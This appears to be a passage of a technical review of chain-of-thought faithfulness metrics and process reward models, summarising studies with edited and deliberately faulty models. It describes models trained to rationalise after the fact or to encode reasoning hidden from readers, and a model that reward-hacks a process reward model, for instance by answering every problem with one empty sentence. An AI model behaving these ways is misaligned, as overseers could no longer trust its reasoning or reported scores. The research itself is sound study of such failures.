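A wrong answer to a changed problem might come from a bad method or an ordinary slip, and testing more variants helps to separate them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model which solved 16/64 always cancels matching digits. That rule gives the wrong value for 716 of the other 719 fractions of the same form, so it would fail on a random one 99.6% of the time. Suppose that a model with a sound method makes a mistake 5% of the time. After one failure, the probability that the model uses the cancelling rule is

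(0.10 × 0.996) / (0.10 × 0.996 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.69

If it also fails on a second fraction, and slips are independent, the probability rises to about 98%.

This is strong evidence about how the model usually simplifies fractions, but it may not use the same method every time. A solution to 16/64 that divides the top and bottom by 16 is valid even if the model fails on every other fraction.

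## Models edited or trained so that their reasoning is known

To test a faithfulness metric, researchers edit a model so that its answer should rest on a fact they have chosen, or train it to have a known fault, and then check whether the metric gives the right result. This comes closer to showing how the model reached a particular answer than rewriting the problem does, which shows only how the model usually works.

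### Seven faithfulness metrics

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) compared seven metrics in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*. The first four in the table come from Lanham et al. (2023).

| Metric | What it alters or compares | Result that counts as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cuts the chain of thought short and asks for an answer | The answer stays the same |
| Adding mistakes | Inserts a mistake and has the model rewrite what follows | The answer stays the same |
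| Filler tokens | Replaces the whole chain with dots | The answer stays the same |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the chain and has the model continue | The answer changes |
| Simulatability | Compares how well a second model, the simulator, predicts the answer with and without the explanation | The explanation doesn't help |
| Counterfactual edits | Inserts a random adjective or adverb into the question | The answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention the new word |
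| CC-SHAP | Compares the words in the question that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation | The two patterns of influence differ |

CC-SHAP measures influence with Shapley values, which average how much the output changes when a word joins different subsets of the other words.

Each test can mislabel a chain. Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by dividing the top and bottom by 16, and a researcher changes one step to say that 64/16 is 5. A careful model may correct the mistake and still answer 1/4, so the test that adds mistakes would label its reasoning unfaithful. Early answering can mislabel chains on easy problems for the same reason as TRACE. The filler-token test can label an unfaithful chain as faithful, because a row of dots is unusual input and may change the answer for that reason alone.

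### The same answer for different reasons

Diagnosticity comes from earlier work on a simpler kind of explanation, which gives each word of the input an importance score. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, found that faithfulness metrics contradicted each other. For a one-line film review, one metric ranked the explanation from a method called LIME as the best of four, and another ranked it as the worst. To compare the metrics themselves, they defined the diagnosticity of a metric F as

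D(F) = P(F scores u above v, given that u is more faithful than v)

where u and v are two explanations of the same output. Estimating D(F) requires pairs in which one explanation is more faithful, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge the paradox that nobody can guarantee this while the measurement of faithfulness is still in dispute. They settled for pairs that were very likely to be in the right order, by setting explanations from established methods against random importance scores. They also proved that if the chance of a wrong order is below ε, the error in diagnosticity is below ε too.

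Random text wouldn't work as a written explanation, so Zaman and Srivastava used edited models. They edited one model to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both should answer no to "Is Rihanna a singer?" The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is faithful to the first model and unfaithful to the second. For the first model, a good metric should score this explanation higher than "Rihanna is a lawyer, not a singer."

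They built four tasks on this pattern.

| Task | Example | Two reasons for the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fact check | Is Rihanna a singer? No | She is a researcher, or she is a lawyer |
| Analogy | Athens is to Greece as Paris is to France | Both are capitals, or both are just cities in those countries |
| Object counting | How many of countertop, grape and kiwifruit are fruits? Two | Grape and kiwifruit, or countertop and kiwifruit |
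| Multi-hop reasoning | 200 questions that each need several facts | One of the facts differs |

In the main experiments, each edit consisted of stating the new fact in the prompt, so the model's parameters didn't change. The explanations were also synthetic, because the models' own explanations often didn't mention the edited fact. The test therefore measures how a metric scores text that matches the planted fact, which is not quite the same as text that led the model to its answer.

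The table gives diagnosticity for Qwen2.5-7B and then Gemma-2-9B. A metric that ordered each pair by tossing a coin would score 0.5.

| Metric | Fact check | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
| Filler tokens | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
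| Paraphrasing | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP, reasoning before the answer | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.345 / 0.898 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.475 / 0.560 |
| Simulatability | 0.013 / 0.077 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.011 / 0.011 | 0.005 / 0.020 |
| Counterfactual edits | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 |

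Paraphrasing was the most dependable metric. It scored above 0.5 by a statistically significant margin in five of its eight measurements, though never by much. No metric did so on multi-hop reasoning, but there were only 200 pairs, so a score had to reach about 0.57 to be significant, and a small real advantage could have gone unnoticed.

Filler tokens had the best score on fact checking with Qwen and the worst of the graded scores with Gemma. A score of 0.280 means that the metric picked the wrong explanation in most pairs, rather than choosing at random. In discussing early answering, Zaman and Srivastava suggest that a model may be reacting to odd or incomplete text instead of to the loss of its reasoning. If so, anyone using these metrics on a new model would not know in advance whether they tend to pick the right explanation or the wrong one.

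### Ties and failed edits

The scores near zero come mostly from the formula, which counts a pair as a success only when the faithful explanation scores strictly higher. A yes/no metric often gives both explanations the same score, and every such tie counts as a failure. A metric that labelled each explanation faithful at random with probability p would succeed on p(1 − p) of the pairs, which is at most 0.25, so the 0.5 baseline is wrong for yes/no metrics.

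Two of the metrics were almost certain to produce ties. Both explanations in a pair lead to the same answer, so a simulator will predict "no" whether it reads about a researcher or a lawyer. With counterfactual edits, neither synthetic explanation is likely to mention the randomly inserted word.

Zaman and Srivastava also scored the four chain-altering metrics in both yes/no and graded form. On the fact-checking task, early answering scored 0.030 as a yes/no metric and 0.752 when it measured the change in the answer's probability. They conclude that graded scores are more diagnostic. That may well be true, but a graded metric rarely ties, so its score would rise towards 0.5 even if it were useless. On multi-hop reasoning, early answering rose from 0.060 to 0.490, which is no better than chance. Giving half credit for ties would make the comparison fairer. A metric that gets 3% of pairs right,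 gets 1% wrong and ties on the rest would then score 0.51 instead of 0.03.

The other weakness is that some edits failed. Zaman and Srivastava checked them using perplexity, which is lower for text that a model rates as more probable. If an edit worked, the faithful explanation in a pair should usually have the lower perplexity. This held for nearly all the fact-checking pairs but for fewer than half of the analogy pairs, probably because facts about famous capitals are hard to override.

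The highest diagnosticity in the study, CC-SHAP's 0.939, comes from the analogy task. That test requires a model that no longer treats Paris as the capital of France, so that an explanation about capitals is unfaithful. If the model still treats Paris as the capital, the label may be reversed, and the high score could reflect a preference for the less faithful explanation. Perplexity is only a rough check on this, since a sentence about capitals may be less surprising just because of its wording. Still, the analogy scores are little evidence about any metric until someone confirms the edits in another way.

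Zaman and Srivastava repeated three tasks with MEMIT, a method that edits a model's parameters. Scores from MEMIT and the original method had correlations of at least 0.90, which they take as a sign that the choice of method matters little. But two of the metrics score close to zero under both methods, while the rest score much higher. That gap alone would produce a high correlation, even if the two methods ranked the remaining metrics quite differently.

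### Training a model to have a fault

Planting a fact controls what a model should reason from. Training a model organism goes further by deliberately making its whole way of reasoning faulty. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3-7B-Think on three kinds of puzzle: making a string of 0s and 1s alternate, calculating dates, and finding the largest connected area in a grid. The puzzles require reasoning, since another small model solved at least 92% of them with a chain of thought and at most 18% without one.

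Each fault had 5,000 training examples per puzzle type. For post-hoc reasoning, the prompt contained the correct answer and the model learned to write out the usual steps anyway. For internalised reasoning, the model learned to write reasoning about a different type of puzzle and then give the correct answer to the puzzle it was given. In encoded reasoning, the written steps carry information through a convention that an ordinary reader would not recognise.

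The team proposed three metrics, each measuring how a change to the reasoning affects the probability p of the model's original answer. They are easiest to read in terms of L = −log p, which is 0 when p = 1 and grows as p falls.

| Metric | Change to the reasoning | Formula | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Remove it | (L_removed − L_original) / (L_removed + L_original) | Near 0 |
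| Paraphrasability | Reword it | (L_original − L_reworded) / (L_original + L_reworded) | Below 0 |
| Substantivity | Replace it with irrelevant reasoning of equal length | (L_replaced − L_original) / (L_replaced + L_original) | Near 0 |

The team tracked how far each faulty model moved from the original on each metric during training. Necessity identified the post-hoc model and Substantivity the internalised one. Paraphrasability identified the encoded model, but its signal weakened later in training, most visibly on the grid puzzle. The team also found it hard to train the internalised and encoded models without losing accuracy, which may explain some departures from the expected pattern.

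The formula for Necessity causes trouble if anyone reads a score on its own. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.99 with reasoning and 0.90 without. Then L is about 0.010 with reasoning and 0.105 without, so

Necessity = (0.105 − 0.010) / (0.105 + 0.010) ≈ 0.83

The maximum is 1, so the model looks strongly dependent on its reasoning, although it would give the same answer nine times out of ten without it. A second model whose probability falls from 0.60 to 0.10 depends on its reasoning far more, yet its Necessity is only 0.64. The formula depends on the ratio of the two L values, and when a model is nearly certain, a small loss of confidence multiplies L many times. Reporting the difference in probability, 0.09 for the first model and 0.50 for the second, would avoid this problem.

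### From trained faults to natural ones

The tests also closely resembled the training that produced the faults. The post-hoc model still had the correct answer in its prompt when the team removed its reasoning, so it could copy the answer. A model that rationalises on its own has no answer in its prompt to copy and gets it from memory or a guess. The Substantivity test replaces a chain with irrelevant reasoning, which the internalised model had already learned to write, so that model was almost guaranteed a low score.

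These results are a sanity check. If Necessity had missed a model with the answer in its prompt, there would be no reason to trust it elsewhere. Passing is weaker evidence than failing would have been, because natural faults are likely to be milder and more mixed. An ordinary model might work through nine steps and skip the tenth, or rationalise on only one problem in twenty.

The team compared groups of solutions, but a detector has to judge each solution individually. If the scores of faulty and healthy solutions followed bell curves of the same width, with averages one standard deviation apart, a cut-off halfway between the averages would catch 69% of the faulty solutions and wrongly flag 31% of the healthy ones. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues also note that they cannot verify their assumption that the original model is healthy, and that removing or replacing a chain may disturb some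 model families more than others because of how their developers trained them.

Researchers planted the loopholes used to test TRACE, but the models learned to exploit them through reinforcement learning, without copying examples of bad reasoning. The resulting faults are therefore somewhat closer to natural ones. Training models that show a fault in only some of their solutions would also help, as would having one team build the faults and another design the metrics.

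### Following the flow of information

The alternative is to validate metrics on ordinary models, which requires another source of labels. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) derive three requirements from the idea that information should pass from the prompt to the chain of thought and then to the answer, with no shortcut from prompt to answer.

| Requirement | Metric | Better when |
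|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency: the chain determines the answer | Uncertainty about the answer for a separate model that sees only the chain | Low |
| Completeness: the prompt adds nothing the chain lacks | KL-DE, the shift in the answer when it can't draw directly on the prompt | Low |
| | Grad-DE, the prompt's share of the answer's sensitivity to the text | Low |
| Necessity: the answer depends on the chain | KL-Nec, the shift in the answer when it can't draw on the chain | High |
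| | Grad-Nec, the chain's share of the answer's sensitivity to the text | High |

The "KL" metrics use Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The "Grad" metrics estimate sensitivity from the model's gradients.

The direct validation is a single comparison of two models on science questions with hints. When a hint changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%, according to four judge models. A good metric should therefore rate Qwen as more faithful. The sufficiency and gradient metrics did, but KL-Nec rated DeepSeek as more faithful.

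With only two models to rank, a metric unrelated to faithfulness has a 50% chance of getting the order right. The two gradient metrics are shares of the same total, so their agreement adds little evidence. Either could reflect another difference between the models, such as the length of their reasoning chains. If every token had the same influence, a 2,000-token chain after a 200-token prompt would account for 91% of the sensitivity, and a 500-token chain would account for 71%. Grad-Nec would therefore score the longer chain as more faithful.

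Acknowledgement rates are a poor standard for a metric of necessity, which may partly explain KL-Nec's reversal. An honest chain can be unnecessary. A model that writes "I'll go with the professor's answer" has acknowledged the hint, but it hardly needs the chain to reach that answer. Jia and colleagues found a separate problem with KL-DE, which varied erratically with the model's certainty once its answers became nearly deterministic.

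They also trained models in ways meant to discourage shortcuts. The sufficiency and gradient metrics mostly improved, along with the rate at which models mentioned hints. This is useful supporting evidence, but most of the methods blocked attention or gradients between the prompt and the answer, or let only the reasoning chain shape the update. These changes are close to what the metrics measure, so some improvement in the scores was to be expected.

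### Predicting what the model will do next

Simulatability failed on the edited models because both explanations led to the same answer. A related question, such as "Is Rihanna a researcher?", would distinguish them. Someone who reads that Rihanna is a researcher can predict that the model will answer yes, while someone who reads that she is a lawyer can predict that it will answer no.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, built a metric on this idea. A predictor model sees a question, the answer that another model gave, and a similar question. It predicts the other model's answer to the similar question, first without the explanation of the original answer and then with it. Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG, is

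NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, so NSG is 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, most built from real records, such as those of two heart patients who differ in at most two characteristics. Every model's explanations helped predict its behavior, with NSG ranging from 11.0% to 36.5%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used human participants as well as model simulators, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

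Some explanations were badly misleading. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors that read the explanation made the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a self-driving car could go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

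An explanation might help a predictor simply because it is a sensible argument for the answer, whoever wrote it. Mayne and colleagues tested this by substituting an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer. NSG fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. They reasonably interpret the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, but about 90% of the gain was available from a model with no access to the reasoning in question. A high NSG is therefore mostly evidence that explanations are informative, and only a small part of it is evidence that they faithfully report what led to the answer.

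NSG also depends on how consistent a model is, because no explanation can predict an answer that changes from one attempt to the next. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason more briefly and found that NSG fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. The drop in NSG correlated much more strongly with the drop in consistency (0.87) than with the drop in length (0.46). On diabetes questions, the original OLMo model answered yes for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and no for 99% of the others. After one version of the training, its reasoning still presented glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers to the same question varied much more, and NSG fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

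The predictor may not use the explanation at all. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, studied this with text classifiers instead of chains of thought. They chose test cases half of which the classifier got wrong, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. On several datasets, predictors with no examples or explanations scored above 0.7, so they must have shared many of the classifier's mistakes. NSG subtracts this baseline. When Poché and colleagues hid the category names, an "explanation" that merely revealed the hidden name beat every real explanation method of its type, and subtracting the baseline doesn't solve this problem.

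### Do the metrics agree?

When there is no trustworthy label to test metrics against, agreement between them might suggest that they measure the same thing. In Zaman and Srivastava's work on hints, metrics disagreed about chains that failed to acknowledge a hint. The filler-tokens metric classified more than 20% of these chains as faithful in many settings, and up to 60% in one. Another metric, which makes a model unlearn one written step at a time and checks whether its direct answer changes, classified at least half of the chains it could assess from Llama-3.2-3B as faithful. For Gemma-3-4B the pattern reversed, with the filler-tokens metric classifying more chains as faithful and the unlearning metric fewer.

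The definitions partly explain the disagreement. The filler-tokens metric classifies a chain as faithful if the answer changes without it. The unlearning metric applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without the chain, and the filler-tokens metric would classify most of those cases as unfaithful.

*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents FaithMATE, a framework for testing whether faithfulness metrics agree. For each question, it uses one metric to pick the most and least faithful of several chains, trains the model to prefer the most faithful one, and checks whether scores on the other metrics also rise. Among the four metrics that work by altering the chain, training on one improved another in 45 of 72 cases on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions.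 If the metrics had nothing in common, about half would improve by chance. The average gains were small, below 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Training on the unlearning metric generalized more reliably, improving the other kind of metric in 47 of 55 cases. Adding mistakes and paraphrasing conflicted most clearly. When adding mistakes was the target, the paraphrasing score fell in 8 of 12 cases. Sun, Wang and colleagues point out that adding mistakes rewards a model for changing its answer when the chain changes, whereas paraphrasing rewards it for keeping its answer. A model that becomes sensitive to any change in the chain would do better on adding mistakes and worse on paraphrasing without becoming more or less faithful. A model made by combining two trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B showed the same conflict on a larger scale. Its early-answering score rose from 0.12 to 0.38, while its paraphrasing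 score moved further from the ideal of 0.

They do not claim that any of the metrics is valid, and agreement between metrics wouldn't establish their validity. Two metrics can rise together because both respond to something else, such as how confident a model is before it reasons.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, studied five models using sparse autoencoders, which describe a model's activity as a small number of active features from a large dictionary. For each problem, they compared the features active when the model answered directly with those active when it answered after reasoning. They then removed the shared features while the model answered directly and measured how far the probability of its answer fell.

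The amount of overlap barely predicted the effect of removal. Among examples with above-average overlap, 54% had an above-average effect, compared with the 50% expected if the two were unrelated. Metrics that only look for similar activity may therefore be misleading. Removing random features that the two answers did not share had almost no effect, so the shared features did matter to the answer.

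It is less clear that their effect measures faithfulness. The study used only problems on which the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning, so features that support this answer are likely to be active both times. For example, if a model explains 36 + 59 = 95 by carrying the 1, the same features could support 95 with and without the explanation, whether or not the model carried anything. The drop in probability also can't exceed the probability of the direct answer, so it will tend to be small on problems that a model can't do without reasoning. For Qwen3-8B it averaged 0.92 on easy science questions but 0.17 on grade-school mathematics, where written steps should matter more.

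### Why a faithful chain can still be invalid

A model that simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the 6s, and writes that it did so, is reasoning faithfully but invalidly. If it can't reach an answer without this step, replacing the step with dots changes the answer, but rewording it doesn't. A reader can also use the explanation to predict that the model will turn 13/34 into 1/4. Nearly every metric in this section should therefore give the solution a high score, which would be correct as a measure of faithfulness.

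A faithfulness metric can therefore help detect flawed-but-correct solutions only when the written flaw played no part in the answer. The right triangle with a hypotenuse miscalculated as 16 is one such case. Changing the 16 to 17 should leave the final perimeter at 30, because the model used 13 to compute it. Miracle steps should be detectable in the same way. But when a model divides by x without ruling out zero, an example of the most common flaw in Mang and colleagues' collection, the written steps may be exactly the ones it used, and the metric would then miss the flaw.

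Even miracle steps are hard to separate from sound solutions with this metric, because it may also flag a valid derivation if the model could already give the answer without one.

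## Tests of whether a metric rewards style over logic

Judge models and process reward models score a solution from its text, so they may accept an invalid argument just because it is written like good mathematics. Testing for this requires solutions whose logic and wording vary independently.

### Crossing soundness with wording

Suppose one solution simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by dividing the top and bottom by 16, and another gets 1/4 by striking out the sixes. A researcher writes each solution twice, once plainly and once in a polished style with headings, notation and connecting phrases. The polished version of the flawed solution might appeal to "the cancellation of common digits".

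The scores below are invented. They are the averages a detector might give over many such sets of four, where 1 is best.

| | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Flawed | 0.30 | 0.62 |

The effect of logic is the difference between the rows, which is 0.50 for plain solutions and 0.22 for polished ones, or 0.36 on average. The effect of style is the difference between the columns, which is 0.04 for sound solutions and 0.32 for flawed ones, or 0.18 on average. Logic has twice the average effect of style, but polish removes more than half of the gap between sound and flawed solutions. With a pass mark of 0.60, the typical flawed but polished solution would pass.

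Two simpler tests would miss this problem. Rewording only sound solutions would change the score by 0.04, and adding flaws only to plain solutions would lower it by 0.50, so the detector would look excellent on both. A rewording test is especially weak on its own, because a detector that gave every solution 0.70 would pass it.

The rewriting must also preserve the flaw. If a language model changes "common digits" to "common factors" while polishing the text, it repairs the argument and makes the label wrong.

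Most of the existing evidence covers only part of this design. Gonzalez and colleagues correlated judges' scores with the density of mathematical typesetting in each proof. The correlation was 0.169 for Qwen 2.5 Max, 0.157 for Llama 4 Maverick, and close to zero for GPT-5.2 Pro. Density therefore accounts for about 3% of the variation in the Qwen and Llama scores. These correlations don't hold soundness fixed, so denser proofs might score higher because they are better. Ma and colleagues found that 80% of the 20 largest disagreements in their grading tests involved polished proofs with fundamental errors.

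*RealMath-Eval* (2026) tested the effect of style by rewriting 72 student answers in a standard format without changing their logic. A judge had misgraded all 72 by at least two points, and it still misgraded 88.9% of them by that much after the rewrite. Some of the rest would probably have been graded more accurately on a second attempt even without the rewrite, so unpolished writing explains little of the judge's errors on these answers.

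*RM-Bench* (2024) tested nearly 40 older reward models that score whole answers and found that even the best struggled to beat random choice when style interfered.

### Rewording and broken logic in PRM-BiasBench

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested process reward models on both kinds of change, though separately. Their benchmark, PRM-BiasBench, applies eight edits to solutions from ProcessBench. GPT-4o made and checked the edits. The table shows the average change in score for two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM. The first four edits should leave the score unchanged, and the other four are meant to lower it.

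| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unjustified assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rewording barely changed either model's scores. The effect of broken logic was uneven, and for Skywork it was mostly weak. The paper is inconsistent about which model detects an unrelated question. According to its text, Skywork reliably penalises the mismatch, with scores typically falling by about 0.8, while Qwen largely misses it. But the averages above show a larger fall for Qwen, and Skywork's average fall of 0.20 is hard to reconcile with a reliable fall of 0.8.

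Some of the edits are also doubtful tests of validity. Removing the question leaves every step unchanged, so a reader could still find the steps valid. The published example of an added assumption, in a solution about remainders, is that two numbers are both greater than 20. This doesn't affect the solution's validity unless a later step depends on it.

The scores were stable under rewording, but the tests may have missed cases where style affects them. Qwen's average fall of 0.85 when the numbers changed means that its original scores averaged at least 0.85 on those solutions. If the rewording tests used similar solutions, they mostly covered ones that Qwen already rated highly, and polish can't raise a score of 0.95 by more than 0.05. In the invented table, the problem was in the row for flawed solutions, where polish raised the scores. The researchers also manually reviewed edits that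 moved a score by more than 0.5 and dropped those with confounding factors. This is reasonable quality control, but it could remove some of the rewordings that affected the scores most.

### When the score becomes the target

Using a detector's score to train a model is a harder test of the detector. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many solutions, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write the kinds that scored well. If a detector supplies the score, training favours any solution the detector passes, including those with flaws it misses.

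A common training objective rewards high scores but penalises drift from the model's original behaviour. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, use its standard solution:

new probability = old probability × e^(score/β) / Z

β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose β is 0.1 and a model writes three kinds of solution to a set of hard problems. The first two columns are invented, and the last is calculated from the formula.

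| Solution | Share before training | Score | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 0.9 | 40% |
| Flawed, and the detector catches it | 90% | 0.1 | 0.3% |
| Flawed, and the detector misses it | 6% | 0.9 | 60% |

Before training, the detector catches 90 of every 96 flawed solutions, a recall of 94%. After training, the same detector's recall is about 0.5%, because nearly all the remaining flaws are ones it can't detect. Training produced ten times as many sound solutions and raised the average score from 0.18 to 0.90, but 60% of solutions were still flawed. A detector's recall on ordinary solutions can therefore be a poor guide to how it will perform as a reward.

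Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME 2024, using only a process reward model's score as the reward. They summarise the result as rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%. With the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Skywork as the reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With Qwen as the reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero.

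AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 3–4% is about one problem. The model was far too weak for this competition and produced hardly any correct solutions for a reward model to score highly. The experiment shows that the reward can rise without any improvement in accuracy, but it is weaker evidence about a model that could already solve a fair share of the problems.

The two reward models encouraged different behaviour. Under Skywork, the model wrote elaborate but flawed solutions, while under Qwen it stopped doing mathematics and answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Qwen was trained to find wrong steps, and the researchers used a solution's lowest step score as its reward. The sentence got a perfect score, which was right in a narrow sense because it makes no mathematical claims and so contains no wrong steps. Requiring a correct answer as well would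 have removed the reward for this response, but it wouldn't have stopped a model from writing a bad argument for a correct answer.

Text added to flawed solutions could also push the smaller Skywork model's scores very high, but it had little or no such effect on the two larger reward models.

### How much of the gain was style

To separate style from content, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained model's solutions to AIME 2025 problems and scored them again with the smaller Skywork model.

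| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, then reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the score by 0.395. Rewording removed 0.169 of that gain, or 43%, which the researchers attribute to style because rewording should leave the mathematics unchanged. They call the other 57% the content component. Accuracy was near zero, so the content component doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning. A model could learn to add unnecessary cases or fake checks of its work, and both would survive rewording.

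The experiment did not score the original model's solutions after the same rewording. If rewording had lowered their score from 0.246 to 0.196, 0.05 of the 0.169 would be a general effect of rewording, and the share due to learned style would be 30%. If rewording had raised their score, the share would be more than 43%. The 43% figure also comes from a single reward model, the smallest of the three.

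Even so, the results contrast with those of PRM-BiasBench. Rewording ordinary solutions changed the larger Skywork model's score by 0.02 on average, while rewording the trained model's solutions changed the smaller one's by 0.169. Differences between the two reward models may explain part of this gap, but training also rewards a model for using phrases that the reward model overrates. Such phrases may be rare in ordinary solutions, so a rewording test on those solutions could easily miss them.

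Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current process reward models work as "fluency detectors" instead of reasoning verifiers, but their results fit better with models that each check some parts of the reasoning and miss others. When they changed the numbers in a question and kept the solution word for word, Qwen's average score fell by 0.85. The solution's fluency had not changed, so Qwen must have been comparing the solution with the question. Qwen's collapse into one empty sentence doesn't look like a preference for fluent mathematics either. The phrase fits Skywork better, especially the smaller version, though the larger version's score still fell by 0.45 when the numbers changed. The study covered only three reward models from two families, and used only two of them for training.

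### Why plausible steps score well

Agrawal and colleagues trace the excess credit for plausible steps partly to the training data. In PRM800K, people marked 73.1% of the steps as correct, although only 14.2% of the solutions were correct throughout. The percentages differ because one error makes a whole solution incorrect, but the steps before the error are still correct.

The usual training objective scores each step separately. A model that could not tell sound steps from flawed ones at all would minimise its training loss by giving every step a score of 0.731. With a pass mark of 0.5, it would pass every flawed step. A real reward model does better, but when it is unsure about a step, the data still bias its score towards a pass.

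PRISM, the team's remedy, trains on pairs of steps that could follow the same partial solution. If r₁ is the score of the sound step and r₂ the score of the flawed one, the loss is

−log(1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)))

which falls as the sound step pulls ahead. Only the difference between the scores matters, so passing everything no longer helps. To get more pairs without more human marking, the team takes a later step from the same solution and treats it as a bad next step. In a quadratic equation, for example, writing down the root before simplifying would count as a bad step.

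The table compares Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B before and after this training. The team uses "false positive" to mean a flawed step that the reward model accepts, which is a miss in this report's terms.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| PRMBench: flawed steps passed | 69.3% | 47.1% |
| PRMBench: sound steps rejected | 4.3% | 12.7% |
| ProcessBench, olympiad problems: errors located | 54.6% | 58.5% |
| ProcessBench, olympiad problems: sound solutions passed | 85.5% | 72.6% |
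| ProcessBench, olympiad problems: F1 | 66.7 | 64.8 |

On PRMBench, recall rose from about 31% to 53% while the false-alarm rate tripled. A stricter pass mark would also have raised both, but Agrawal and colleagues compared the two models over a range of pass marks and found that PRISM had the better trade-off. On ProcessBench, PRISM located slightly more errors but rejected many more sound solutions, and F1 stayed about the same or fell on the harder problems. The artificial pairs may partly explain these weaker results, because a step that comes early can still be true and follow from what has already been written.

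The evidence that imbalanced training data causes the bias is mixed. The training pairs are balanced, with one sound step and one flawed step each. When trained on them with the ordinary objective, the same reward model still passed 67.3% of flawed steps, compared with 61.8% under the new objective. If imbalance were the main cause, balanced data should have helped more, unless this additional training was too brief to undo what the model had already learned. Not all models show the bias. GenPRM-7B, which writes out a critique, passed only 26% of flawed steps, but it also rejected 48% of sound ones.

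The team also used PRISM as a reward for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on grade-school problems was 42.5%, compared with 31.2% when the original Qwen model supplied the reward. Accuracy fell slightly on two of the harder sets. These results come from checking answers against an answer key, which is independent of the reward but can't show whether the reasoning behind the correct answers improved.

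### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A reward model can reach the right verdict through bad reasoning. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied models that compare two answers to a request, list their reasons and choose the better one. They measured rationale consistency, the share of human experts' reasons that also appear in the model's list. Each of the model's reasons can match only one human reason, so one vague reason can't count as several matches.

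In one case, a user wanted adverts for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The first answer left out the name and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3 chose the second answer, citing both faults. The smaller o3-mini also chose it, but cited its emoji and the heading that described the adverts as under 100 characters, apparently without counting. Of the four human reasons, o3's explanation matched three and o3-mini's matched none. Over the whole benchmark, the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

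The researchers then trained reward models using two different rewards. The first depended only on the verdict. The second multiplied the first reward by a score for matching human reasons, so it was zero for a wrong verdict and low for a right verdict with poor reasons.

| | Before training | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, general requests | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
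| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

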